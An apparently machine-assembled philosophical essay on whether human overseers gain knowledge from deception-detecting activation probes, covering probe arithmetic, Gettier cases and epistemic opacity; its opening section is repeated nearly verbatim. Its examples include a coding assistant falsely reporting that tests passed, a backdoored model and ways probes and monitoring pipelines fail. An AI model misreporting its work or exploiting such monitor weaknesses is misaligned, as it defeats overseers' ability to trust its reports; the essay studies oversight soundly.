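# Can an overseer know what an interpretability tool reveals about a model?

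## What an overseer reads when a probe reports on a model

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained AI model rather than what the model outputs. One of its most widely used tools is the probe, a small classifier that uses numbers from inside a neural network to predict some property that a person cares about, such as whether a word is a verb or whether the model is deceiving its user. Researchers first used probes to find out what information a network held at each point in its processing. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which concerns Google's Gemini models, describes how later work turned them into safety monitors. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), probes now screen for misuse in production.

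This change gave probes a new kind of user, the overseer, meaning anyone responsible for judging whether an AI model is behaving acceptably. She may not have helped build the tools she relies on. She sees a number, a warning flag, or a sentence in a report, and forms a belief about the model from it. Whether that belief can be knowledge is a question for epistemology, the philosophical study of what knowledge is and when people have it. The answer depends a good deal on exactly what she thinks she knows. To see this, we need to look at how the probe produces its number.

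### How a linear probe works

A language model splits text into small pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called activations. Most probes use the residual stream, which *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes as a shared memory running through the whole model. Each layer adds two updates to this list, one that brings in information from other tokens and one that processes the token by itself. The activations halfway up the stack are therefore a running total of what the layers below have contributed. Training, not an engineer, determines what each number represents, and it leaves no record of what that is.

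To build a deception probe, developers start by collecting examples of the model being honest and examples of it being deceptive, and they label each one. According to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), they usually use only tens to hundreds of examples, which are almost always synthetic. A common shortcut is to give the model the same simple task with two contrasting prompts, one that calls for honesty and one that calls for deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of prompt accounted for 70.6% of the variance in how well their probes performed.

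The developers then run the model on the examples, without changing it, and record the activations at one layer. Choosing the layer is partly guesswork. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compared layers one fifth and two thirds of the way up the model and found that the better depth depended on the dataset.

Next comes the fitting. Write h for a recorded list of activations. The probe has one weight for each entry of h, which together make up a list w, and a single extra number b, the bias. Its output is

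score = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The expression w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The bias b raises or lowers this sum, and the sigmoid converts the total to a number between 0 and 1, with a total of zero becoming 0.5. A training algorithm gradually adjusts w and b until deceptive examples tend to score near 1 and honest ones near 0. Moustafa and colleagues also tried an even cruder method, which subtracts the average of the honest activations from the average of the deceptive ones and uses the difference as w.

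Last, somebody chooses a threshold, the score above which the probe's output counts as a detection. Moustafa and colleagues used 0.5 by default. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed lies.

Here is a toy case. A coding assistant has told a user that its program passed every test. At the chosen layer the activations are h = (1.5, 0.4, 0.9). The deception probe has weights w = (0.8, −0.5, 1.2), bias b = −1.0 and a threshold of 0.7. Then

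w·h = (0.8 × 1.5) + (−0.5 × 0.4) + (1.2 × 0.9) = 1.2 − 0.2 + 1.08 = 2.08

w·h + b = 2.08 − 1.0 = 1.08

score = sigmoid(1.08) ≈ 0.75

Since 0.75 exceeds 0.7, the system raises a flag.

Real activation vectors have thousands of entries instead of three. A reply also has many tokens, each with its own vector, so a working probe needs a way to combine them. Moustafa and colleagues average the activations over the whole reply before scoring it. The toy case otherwise leaves out very little, and the arithmetic of a real probe is just as simple. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) points out that getting the activations takes no extra computation, because the model already computes them to answer.

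The probe's arithmetic is connected to deception only through the labels the developers gave the recordings. If they had sorted the same recordings by politeness, the same procedure would have produced a politeness probe with different weights, and its scores would look just as authoritative.

### From the activations to the overseer's belief

A monitoring program computes the probe's score, 0.75, compares it with the threshold of 0.7 and writes a flag to a log. At the end of the week, an analyst or another program goes through the log and adds a line to a report: "The deception probe flagged one reply, about software tests." The overseer reads the line and comes to believe that the model deceived a user about software tests.

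Each stage loses information. The probe reduces three numbers (in practice thousands) to one score. That score then becomes a yes, which looks the same whether the score was 0.71 or 0.99. The line in the report omits the score, the threshold, and which lies the developers had in mind when they labelled their examples.

The statement that the overseer has not directly observed what she believes in could mean two things. It could mean that she has not observed the internal state that the score is supposed to indicate, whatever in the model makes this a deception and not a mistake. Or it could mean that she has not observed the score. An engineer with the log open sees the 0.75, but she is no closer than the overseer to seeing a deception.

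The distinction matters in practice because each gap needs a different remedy. Giving the overseer access to the log closes the gap between her and the score, but it doesn't narrow the gap between the score and the model's state. Testing the probe more thoroughly might narrow that second gap, but it won't help her if the result is garbled in the summary she reads.

### Four claims in one sentence

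Someone who says of the toy case that "the probe caught the model deceiving a user" may be claiming very little or a great deal.

The overseer is making at least a *score claim*, that the probe gave 0.75 on this reply. This describes the output of a calculation, so anyone with the activations and the weights can check it. However, the same model computes slightly different activations depending on how many requests the server processes together and at what numerical precision. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* reports an experiment that evaluated 768 probes across such configurations. This noise did no harm to probes that worked on the activations of a fixed prompt, so the score claim is reliable at least in that setting.

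A *decodability claim* is the stronger claim that the labelled property, here deception, can be predicted from the activations. A single score cannot establish this. If someone had typed in the weights (0.8, −0.5, 1.2) at random, the toy probe would still have produced 0.75, and the score claim would still be true. Supporting the decodability claim requires a record of the probe's success on labelled examples outside its training data. The claim is also implicitly limited to examples like those. In one of the tests by Moustafa and colleagues, a probe caught 99% of the lies models told when instructed to convince a user of something false about themselves, but practically none of the lies in which models denied having hazardous knowledge.

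The next claim, the *use claim*, is that the model's later computation depends on the information that the probe decodes. A probe can also decode information that the model doesn't use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, gives the example of information left over from earlier processing, which remains in the activations but isn't used by any later layer. In the toy case, the use claim implies that the weighted sum of 2.08 reflects something that helped produce the sentence about the tests, but the score would be 0.75 whether or not it did.

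The last claim is the *state claim*, that the model is in the state the probe is named after, in this case that it was deceiving the user. This is what the overseer's sentence most naturally means. It is stronger than the use claim because deception is more than a piece of information with effects. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard philosophical view of deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief. An honest mistake or a misunderstood joke can also cause a false belief, but neither is deception on this view because the false belief is not intended.

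It is easy to miss the step from saying that a model uses some information to saying that it is in a particular state, such as intending to deceive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a model for which the first claim is true and the second probably isn't. Researchers had trained the model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name was Alice. Its computation plainly depends on whether it is talking to Alice, and a probe could presumably pick this up. Yet the most likely explanation is that the model has acquired a reflex and isn't trying to get Alice to believe anything in particular. The paper compares it to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, and then plays in the garden. The dog may be manipulating its owner, but more likely it has learned that whining gets the door opened. If it just carries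 on whining when the owner is visibly sceptical, that suggests a habit.

The coding assistant could be like the dog. It may have learned in training that such conversations end with "all tests passed". Smith and colleagues raise other possibilities that also fit the toy case. The model may be playing a character that the prompt suggested, or the prompt may have changed what the model takes to be true, so that it is sincere here even though it contradicts its answers elsewhere. Distinguishing these possibilities requires answering questions about the model's beliefs and goals. Smith and colleagues think that, for current language models, such questions are at best difficult to answer and at worst may have no determinate answer.

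The overseer might make the state claim easier to establish by calling a reply deceptive whenever it predictably misleads people, whatever happened inside the model, but then there was little reason to build a probe. Williams and colleagues consider this proposal and answer that if deception lies wholly in the effect on users, the model's internals have no bearing on whether it occurred. Their answer seems right to me as a matter of logic.

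## What an overseer reads when a probe reports on a model

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained AI model. One of its most widely used tools is the probe, a small classifier that uses numbers from inside a neural network to predict a property of interest, such as whether a word is a verb or whether the model is deceiving its user. Researchers first used probes to find out which information a network held at which point in its processing. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which concerns Google's Gemini models, describes how later work used probes as safety monitors. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), probes now run in production to screen for misuse.

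This change gave probes a new kind of user, the overseer, meaning anyone responsible for judging whether an AI model is behaving acceptably. She may have had no part in building the tools she relies on. She receives a number, a warning flag, or a sentence in a report, and forms a belief about the model based on it. Whether such a belief can be knowledge is a question for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies what knowledge is and when people have it. The answer depends a good deal on exactly what she thinks she knows. To see why, we need to look at how the probe produces the number.

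### How a linear probe works

A language model splits text into small pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Many probes use the activations in the residual stream, which *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes as a shared memory running through the whole model. Each layer computes two updates, one that brings in information from other tokens and one that works on the token by itself, and adds both to the stream. The activations halfway up the stack are therefore a running total of everything the layers below have contributed. Training, rather than an engineer, determines what each number represents, and it produces no record of what the numbers mean.

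To build a deception probe, developers start by collecting and labeling examples of the model being honest and examples of it being deceptive. They need only tens to hundreds of examples, which are almost always synthetic, according to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026). One shortcut is to give the model the same simple material under two instructions, one that calls for honesty and one that calls for deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of prompt accounted for 70.6% of the variance in how well their probes performed.

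The developers then run the model on the examples, without changing it, and record the activations at one layer, which they choose partly by guesswork. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared layers one fifth and two thirds of the way up the model and found that the better depth depended on the dataset.

Next comes the fitting. Write h for a recorded list of activations. The probe has one weight for each entry of h, which together make up a list w, and a single extra number b, the bias. Its output is

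score = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The expression w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The bias shifts this sum up or down, and the sigmoid converts the total to a number between 0 and 1, with a total of zero becoming 0.5. A training algorithm gradually adjusts w and b until deceptive examples tend to score near 1 and honest ones near 0. Moustafa and colleagues also tried an even cruder method, which sets w to the average of the deceptive activations minus the average of the honest ones.

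Last, somebody sets a threshold above which a score counts as a detection. A default of 0.5 is fairly common. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed lies.

Here is a toy case. A coding assistant has told a user that its program passed every test. At the chosen layer the activations are h = (1.5, 0.4, 0.9). The deception probe has weights w = (0.8, −0.5, 1.2), bias b = −1.0 and a threshold of 0.7. Then

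w·h = (0.8 × 1.5) + (−0.5 × 0.4) + (1.2 × 0.9) = 1.2 − 0.2 + 1.08 = 2.08

w·h + b = 2.08 − 1.0 = 1.08

score = sigmoid(1.08) ≈ 0.75

Since 0.75 exceeds 0.7, the system raises a flag.

Real activation vectors have thousands of entries, not the three in this example. A reply also has many tokens, each with its own vector, so a working probe needs a way to combine them. Moustafa and colleagues average the activations over the whole reply before scoring it. The toy case otherwise leaves out very little, since a real probe's arithmetic is just as simple. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) points out that obtaining the activations takes no extra computation, because the model already produces them when it answers.

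Only the labels connect the probe's arithmetic to deception. If the developers had sorted the same recordings by politeness, the same procedure would have produced a politeness probe with different weights, and its scores would look just as authoritative.

### From the activations to the overseer's belief

A monitoring program computes the probe's score of 0.75, compares it with the threshold of 0.7, and writes a flag to a log. At the end of the week, an analyst or another program goes through the log and adds a line to a report: "The deception probe flagged one reply, about software tests." The overseer reads the line and comes to believe that the model deceived a user about software tests.

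Each stage loses information. The probe reduces three numbers (in practice thousands) to a single score, and the threshold turns that score into a yes, so a score of 0.71 looks the same as one of 0.99. The line in the report omits the score, the threshold, and which lies the developers had in mind when they labelled their examples.

If we say that the overseer has not directly observed what she believes in, we could mean that she has not observed the internal state the developers built the probe to detect, or that she has not observed the score. The internal state is whatever in the model makes this a deception and not a mistake. An engineer who sees the 0.75 in the log has observed the score but still has not observed a deception.

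The distinction matters in practice because the two problems need different remedies. Giving the overseer access to the log lets her see the score itself, but doesn't make the score reflect the model's state any more accurately. More thorough testing of the probe might improve that accuracy, but it won't help her if the summary she reads misreports the result.

### Four claims in one sentence

Someone who says of the toy case that "the probe caught the model deceiving a user" may be claiming very little or a great deal.

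At the least, she is making a *score claim*: the probe gave 0.75 on this reply. Anyone with the activations and the weights can check this by repeating the calculation. However, the same model computes slightly different activations depending on how many requests the server processes together and at what numerical precision. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* describes an experiment with 768 probes in which this noise did no harm to probes applied to the activations of a fixed prompt, so the score claim is reliable at least in that setting.

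A *decodability claim* is the stronger claim that a classifier can predict the labelled property, here deception, from the activations. A single score cannot establish this. The toy probe would have produced 0.75, and the score claim would have been true, even if someone had picked the weights (0.8, −0.5, 1.2) at random. A decodability claim needs evidence that the probe succeeds on labelled examples not used in training, and it implicitly covers only examples like those. For instance, one probe that Moustafa and colleagues tested caught 99% of the lies in a game where the model had to convince a user of something false about itself, but almost none of the lies in which the model denied having hazardous knowledge.

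A further claim, the *use claim*, is that the model's later computation depends on the information the probe decodes. A probe can also decode information that the model doesn't use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, mentions information left over from earlier processing that remains in the activations but that no later layer uses. In the toy case, the use claim implies that whatever raised the weighted sum to 2.08 also helped produce the sentence about the tests, but the score would be 0.75 whether or not it did.

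The last claim is the *state claim*, that the model is in the state the probe is named after, which here means that it was deceiving the user. This is the most natural reading of the overseer's sentence. It is a stronger claim than the use claim because deception is more than a piece of information with effects. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) presents the standard philosophical view that to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief. An honest mistake or a joke taken seriously can also cause a false belief, but neither is deception on this view because the false belief isn't intended.

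It is easy to move from a use claim to a state claim without noticing, but in the following case the first holds and the second probably doesn't. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a model that researchers trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name was Alice. The model's computation plainly depends on the fact that it is talking to Alice, and a probe could presumably detect this. The most likely explanation, though, is that the model has acquired a reflex and has no aim of getting Alice to believe anything in particular. Smith et al. compare it to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, and then plays in the garden. The dog may be manipulating its owner, or it may simply have learned that whining opens doors. If it just carries on whining when the owner is visibly sceptical, that would suggest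 a habit.

The coding assistant could be like the dog. It may have learned in training that such conversations end with "all tests passed". Smith and colleagues raise other possibilities that fit the toy case. The model may be playing a character suggested by the prompt, or the prompt may have changed what the model takes to be true, so that it is sincere here even though it contradicts its answers elsewhere. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing the model's beliefs and goals. Smith and colleagues say that questions about the beliefs and goals of current language models are difficult to settle at best, and may have no determinate answer.

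Williams and colleagues argue persuasively that trying to detect deception from a model's internals only makes sense if the internals have some bearing on whether it is deception. The state claim would be easier to establish if the overseer called a reply deceptive whenever it predictably misleads people, whatever went on inside the model. But if deception depended only on the effect on users, there would have been little reason to build a probe.

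How much an overseer needs to claim depends on what she plans to do with the probe's result. Barez and colleagues consider triage, or picking out cases for a closer look, a proper use of probing, and judging a model's safety from probe results an improper one. The decodability claim is enough for an overseer who only wants to know which conversations to read, but not for one who writes in her own report that the model deceived a user.

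### Why a true belief may not be knowledge

Suppose the state claim is true: the assistant never ran the tests, and it meant the user to think it had. If the overseer believes this, does she know it?

A true belief is not necessarily knowledge, because it can be true by luck. Russell wrote in *My Philosophical Development* (1959) that only some true beliefs are knowledge, and gave an example he had already used in 1948. A man looks at a stopped clock that he thinks is going, and he happens to look when it shows the right time. His belief about the time is true, but he does not know the time.

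OpenStax's textbook chapter *7.2 Knowledge* adds that the clock has a reputation for reliability, which gives the man a good reason for his belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* gives the traditional definition of knowledge, which says that a person knows that p if and only if p is true, she believes that p, and she is justified in believing that p. The man meets all three conditions, which is a problem for the definition. The American philosopher Edmund Gettier made this problem famous in 1963 with two cases of his own, and philosophers have been trying to repair the definition ever since.

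An overseer can easily form a true belief about a model by luck, like someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock. Suppose the monitoring software has frozen and keeps attaching last week's flag to the current conversation. She reads the flag and concludes that the assistant deceived the user about the tests, and by coincidence it did. Or suppose the software works and the score of 0.75 is genuine, but the probe responds to the vocabulary of software testing rather than deception. Then she may well know the score, and her belief about the model's state is true, but she would have held the same belief if the assistant had been telling the truth. Natarajan and colleagues report that deception probes do pick up spurious correlations and raise false alarms on honest replies.

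One repair, which OpenStax credits to Gilbert Harman, is to require that the person's reasoning not rely on a falsehood. This rules out knowledge in both cases, because the man falsely assumed that the clock was going and the overseer falsely assumed that the probe responds to deception. It does not rule out knowledge in the case of Henry, who drives through a film set full of fake barns, looks by chance at the only real one, and thinks "that is a barn". Henry relies on no false premise, but it still seems wrong to say that he knows, because he could so easily have been looking at a façade. An overseer whose flag is the one correct alarm in a week of false ones is in roughly the same position.

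### Does she have to be able to say why?

So a knower needs something that keeps her belief from being true by luck. Internalists and externalists have long disputed whether she must also be aware of it. In *Internalism Defended*, Feldman and Conee describe the dispute as one about which states, events and conditions can contribute to justification. In the version of internalism that matters most here, the knower must be able to call to mind, on reflection, the reasons or evidence that justify her belief. Externalists deny that she needs this. It may be enough that her belief is related to the fact in the right way, for instance that her method would not have led her to the belief if it had been false.

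Two overseers at different companies could read identical reports, have the same training and memories, and defend their conclusions in the same terms, even though one report came from a probe that works and the other from a probe that responds to vocabulary. An internalist about justification has to say that both overseers are equally justified, while an externalist can say that only the one whose report came from the working probe is.

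The best-known case against externalism comes from Laurence BonJour, writing in 1980. Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that clairvoyance exists or that he has it. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York, and his power has got it right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* lays out the argument in steps:

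1. On externalist views, the external conditions that turn a belief into knowledge also make it justified.
2. On externalist views, Norman's belief is knowledge.
3. So on externalist views, Norman's belief is justified.
4. But it isn't justified.
5. So externalist views are mistaken.

Externalists have attacked both the first step and the fourth. Against the fourth, they offer cases that resemble Norman's but support the opposite conclusion. In one, by Amia Srinivasan, a young British woman of Arab descent leaves a dinner convinced that her polite host is racist. She cannot name anything he did, but he is racist, and she has registered cues too subtle for her to recall. Many people want to say that she knows, and Srinivasan adds that she is justified. Against the first step, some point to workers who reliably sort male chicks from female ones without knowing how, and conclude that a person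 can have knowledge without justification. Mixed views require both a reliable source and something on the believer's side, so Norman's case does not count against them.

The overseer is rarely in exactly Norman's position, because somebody has usually told her that the probe was tested, and her company's decision to deploy it is some evidence that it works. She would be in his position if she found an unmarked red light on her desk and began to believe the worst of the model whenever it lit up. But even in ordinary cases, an overseer can meet one of the two demands, for reasons she can give and for a real connection to the fact, without meeting the other. If she has a thick validation report for a probe that has since stopped working, she has the reasons without the connection. A colleague who uses a working probe but has never read anything about it has the connection but can give almost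 no reasons for her belief.

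## Epistemic opacity and whether it rules out knowledge

Neither the overseer with the thick validation report nor her colleague with the working probe can follow what happens inside the model between the user's question and the activations that the probe uses. Philosophers of science call such a process epistemically opaque. If nobody could know something through an opaque process, the engineers would be no better off than the overseer. Whether opacity rules out knowledge depends on what opacity is, and philosophers disagree about that.

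### Humphreys's two definitions

Most of the debate starts from two definitions that the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008):

- A process is *epistemically opaque* to an agent X at a time t if and only if it has some epistemically relevant element that X does not know at t.
- A process is *essentially epistemically opaque* to X if and only if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of those elements.

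An element is epistemically relevant, roughly, if it bears on whether X should accept the result. Humphreys says that which elements are relevant depends on the kind of process, and sometimes on the person. One reader of a mathematical proof may regard a step as part of the justification, while another finds it too trivial to include.

The first definition mentions an agent and a time because what is known varies between people and changes as they learn. If the overseer doesn't know on Monday that the probe's threshold is 0.7, but finds out on Tuesday, the process is no longer opaque to her in that respect. It was never opaque in that respect to the engineer who chose the threshold. The second definition leaves out the time because it covers cases where the agent can't learn what she is missing. Humphreys thought most simulations were essentially opaque to humans, since no person or group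 could reproduce or understand such fast and complex computations. A language model performs billions of multiplications to write a reply, so it seems to be essentially opaque to humans too.

Humphreys concluded from this that computational science needs an epistemology that is not centred on human abilities. Philosophers from Locke and Hume onwards had mostly studied human knowledge and taken human senses and reasoning as the standard. Large research teams had already posed some difficulty for this approach, because no single member understands everything the team does. A team can at least divide its work among people, but people could not get through a simulation's calculations however they divided them. Scientists rely on simulations all the same, and Humphreys thought that machines had become the better authorities in a growing number of fields. He called the problem of how people can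 evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities the "anthropocentric predicament".

Humphreys held that an opaque computation can give us knowledge even if no human can survey how the machine arrived at the result. Someone sceptical about probes can accept his account of computation but still require that a human be able to survey the process, and so deny that probes give an overseer knowledge. The overseer also can't simply defer to the machine as the better authority, because her job is to decide whether a machine deserves to be trusted.

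### Disputes about what opacity is

The weak point in the definitions is the phrase "epistemically relevant elements". Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, points out that we can divide a computation into elements in several ways, and argues that each way creates a problem for Humphreys's definition. If we divide it coarsely, the process in the toy case has only a few elements: the model produces activations, the probe computes a weighted sum, and a program compares the score with 0.7. These are all relevant, but the overseer could learn them quickly. If we divide it finely, the process has billions of elements, one for each multiplication. She can't know all of those, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant.

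Beisbart also doubts that knowing every element would be enough. He imagines a super-scientist who has checked each calculation in a simulation but may still not grasp how the steps are connected, or what would have happened if one had gone differently. He therefore proposes that a method is opaque to the extent that average scientists find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. Knowing why requires only knowing an explanation, which someone else may have supplied. Understanding why also requires being able to work out how the outcome would change under slightly different conditions. He gives the example of a climate model that predicted a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. A scientist can explain this figure by citing the model's starting state and equations, but would find it extremely difficult to infer what the figure would have been if the model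 had treated clouds differently.

We can ask the same sort of question about the toy probe. If the third activation had been 0.6 instead of 0.9, the total would have been 0.72 and the score 0.67, too low for a flag. Working this out takes only simple arithmetic. But the overseer wants to know whether the probe would have flagged the reply if the assistant really had run the tests, and that depends on what the activations would have been. She could find out by having someone run the model on an altered conversation. Beisbart considers this remedy for simulations and says it often takes too much computing time, since a climate model may have to cover 400 years in half-hour steps. The remedy is much more practical for probes because language models answer in seconds, although each run settles only one such question and doesn't explain the result.

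Opacity in Beisbart's sense comes in degrees, and San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that Humphreys's definitions allow for degrees too. A process becomes less opaque to an overseer as she obtains the log, then the weights, and then the training examples. If the opacity is essential, her own nature limits how far she can reduce it. On a more practical reading of Humphreys, in a post on the blog Crooked Timber (2026), opacity depends on whether the person responsible can survey the steps in time to make her decision, and on how much effort that takes. By that standard, a process could be opaque to an overseer with two hundred flags to review by Friday but not to one with three.

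All of these accounts attribute opacity to some limitation of the person trying to know. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from such limitations and would remain if they were removed. This might happen with a probe trained to detect deception if every deceptive reply in its training set were about software and every honest one were about cooking. The examples would fit a software detector just as well as a deception detector, so even a mind with unlimited speed and memory would need different examples to find out which of the two the developers had built. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (2023) makes a related criticism of Humphreys, that overcoming the agent's limitations is not always the best way to deal with opacity.

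In a 2016 paper that Beisbart cites, Newman argues that the opacity of simulations is not essential and that programmers could avoid it by constructing their software properly. Climate models are an obvious target for this criticism. Creel explains in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that modellers keep adding submodels of clouds, oceans and ice, and make them work together with kludges, local fixes that no theory motivates. Newman's criticism could well be true of the software that turns probe scores into weekly reports, because people write that software and could write it more clearly. It has much less force against the language model, because nobody wrote the model's weights.

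### Which part is opaque, and in what respect?

The process behind the overseer's belief includes a model, a probe and a reporting pipeline, and each could be opaque in a different way. Creel distinguishes three forms of transparency that help to separate these kinds of opacity. *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the high-level algorithm a program uses to turn inputs into outputs. *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. *Run transparency* is knowledge of how the program ran on a particular occasion, including the data and the hardware. Someone can have any one of these without the other two.

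| | Functional | Structural | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Engineers know the training algorithm but not the rule the model learned | They can read the code for each layer, but not how the weights produce the learned rule | They can record the input, the hardware and the activations |
| Linear probe | A weighted sum, a sigmoid and a threshold | A few lines of code | Anyone with the recorded activations can repeat the calculation |
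| Reporting pipeline | Its developers can state the rules for what goes into a report | Clear if they built it well | Clear only if someone keeps and checks the logs |

The model's most serious gap is in functional transparency. Creel notes that machine learning involves at least two algorithms, one that guides training and one that training produces, and we can know the first without knowing the second. An engineer with the input and all the weights could trace every artificial neuron's response, at least in a smaller network, and still not know why the network gave its answer or how much each neuron contributed.

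In the pipeline, a lack of run transparency can do the most damage. When the monitoring software freezes and attaches last week's flag to this week's conversation, its code may be fine, so reading the code won't reveal the problem, but a record of what ran and when would. Structural faults can also go unnoticed for a long time. Creel describes how cosmologists discovered coding errors only when they implemented the same model in two standard software packages and compared the results.

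The linear probe seems to have no such problems. We can write out the toy probe in full:

score = sigmoid(0.8h₁ − 0.5h₂ + 1.2h₃ − 1.0)

The probe is nothing more than this formula, but we can't tell from the formula what the probe learned to track. Duede (2022) explains in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that an ordinary linear regression is easy to interpret because its variables correspond to observed features of the thing it describes. If a formula predicts the price of a house from its floor area and its distance from the station, we can read off how much each matters. The probe's formula has a similar form, but h₁, h₂ and h₃ don't correspond to anything anyone has observed. h₃ might be high when the model is about to assert something it has computed to be false, or whenever the conversation is about tests, and its weight would be 1.2 in either case.

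Finding out which entry the probe relies on most wouldn't be enough. Creel discusses a well-known model of elections in which the party in power wins if the economy is strong. The correlation is fairly robust, but it doesn't explain how a strong economy leads to re-election. Similarly, developers might discover that nearly all the probe's accuracy comes from h₃, but they would still have to find out what h₃ represents.

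### The argument from opacity to ignorance

We can now state the tempting thought as an argument:

1. To know something through a process, a person must know the epistemically relevant elements of that process.
2. The overseer cannot know all the epistemically relevant elements of the process that leads from the model's computation to her belief.
3. So she does not know, through that process, what she believes about the model.

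The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise is hard to reconcile with what people know by sight. A four-year-old who sees a dog in the garden knows that it is there, though she has never heard of a retina. Nor does anyone else have to understand the process, because people knew things by sight long before anyone understood how vision works. Similarly, a father who reads 39.2 °C on a thermometer knows that his daughter has a fever, though he may have no idea how the device turns heat into digits. Humphreys treats it as a long-standing question whether users of scientific instruments must know what happens between input and output. Beisbart adds that if they needn't, many details of a computation may be irrelevant too.

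A defender of the first premise could say that the father does need to know a few things, such as whether the thermometer works and whether his daughter has just had a hot drink. If those are the relevant elements, the first premise is plausible. But the overseer can learn similar things about a probe, such as which examples the developers trained it on, how often it has been wrong, and whether the company has changed the model since, so the second premise looks false. The argument only works if "relevant elements" means a few practical facts in the first premise and everything inside the model in the second.

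Still, the father has an advantage over the overseer. He can feel his daughter's forehead or try another thermometer, so he would soon notice if his thermometer always showed 39.2 °C. He doesn't need to know how it works because he has other ways to catch its mistakes. The overseer has few independent ways to check whether a model is deceiving someone, which makes it more important to be able to look inside. Creel makes the same point about scientific computing, where results can often be verified only by computation, so transparency helps scientists detect errors. Opacity therefore handicaps the overseer, even though the first premise is false. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán is less troubled by opacity because he bases justification on an algorithm's reliability rather than on what people can show about its internal mechanisms.

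Most accounts of opacity give the second premise less support than it needs. Humphreys's weaker definition concerns what the overseer doesn't know now, not what she can't know. His stronger definition supports the premise if every multiplication in the model is relevant, which Beisbart questions. If San Pedro is right, the overseer might fall short of complete knowledge by a little or a lot, and we would need a reason to think that a little is too much. Beisbart's definition requires only that knowing and understanding be difficult. He also thinks understanding why an outcome arose is usually the harder part, and the overseer could know that a model deceived a user without understanding why. Alvarado's account supports the premise most, because his kind of opacity would persist however much the overseer learned or however clever she became. Even then, someone might remove it by changing the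 method or collecting better examples.

How much the model's opacity matters also depends on which claim the overseer is making. It doesn't matter for the score claim, and developers can test a decodability claim without understanding the model. The use claim and the state claim are harder because they are about the opaque process itself. The father isn't interested in what goes on inside the thermometer, but to make these claims the overseer needs to know something about what goes on inside the model. She may not need to know all of it, just as a doctor can know that a patient has pneumonia without knowing what every cell in the lungs is doing.

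### Using a flag as a lead or as a finding

Duede thinks philosophers have worried too much about opacity because they have overlooked how scientists use neural networks. He draws on an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which scientists look for promising ideas, and the context of justification, in which they show that an idea is correct. He argues that opacity is mainly a problem when people treat a network's output as a claim that itself needs justification, and need not be one when the output only guides them towards something they then justify by other means.

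One of his cases comes from the mathematics of knots. Researchers suspected a connection between certain geometric properties of knots and certain algebraic ones. They trained a network to predict an algebraic property called the signature from the geometric properties, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance. This was good evidence that the connection existed. They then identified the three geometric quantities that contributed most to the network's accuracy, formed a conjecture about them, revised it after constructing counterexamples, and proved the result. The proof does not depend on the network, so it doesn't matter that nobody knows how the network made its predictions.

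Duede's other case is a neural network that predicts where earthquake aftershocks occur. On a common measure of predictive accuracy, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the network scored 0.85 and the best existing theory scored 0.583. Geophysicists compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found three, all previously neglected, that explained nearly all the variation in the predictions. In Duede's view, the resulting revised theory is justified because it fits physical principles and predicts aftershocks better than the old one, not because a network led to it.

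An overseer can use a probe only to decide which conversations to check. When she sees the flag about software tests, she opens the conversation and asks an engineer for the record of which programs ran. If it shows that no tests ran, she knows from the record that the assistant's statement was false. If she instead reports a deception based on the flag alone, she is treating the flag as a finding, and any doubts about the probe are also doubts about her report.

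The overseer is worse off than the mathematicians in two respects. First, they could finish with a proof, but the record of what ran can establish only that the assistant said something false, not whether it meant to mislead the user. Second, when a network fails to suggest a good conjecture, mathematicians miss an opportunity but don't form a false belief. The overseer may form one if she reads only the conversations the probe flags and concludes that the others were fine. She is then treating the absence of a flag as a finding, even if she thinks of the probe purely as a source of leads.

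### How astronomers weigh opaque methods

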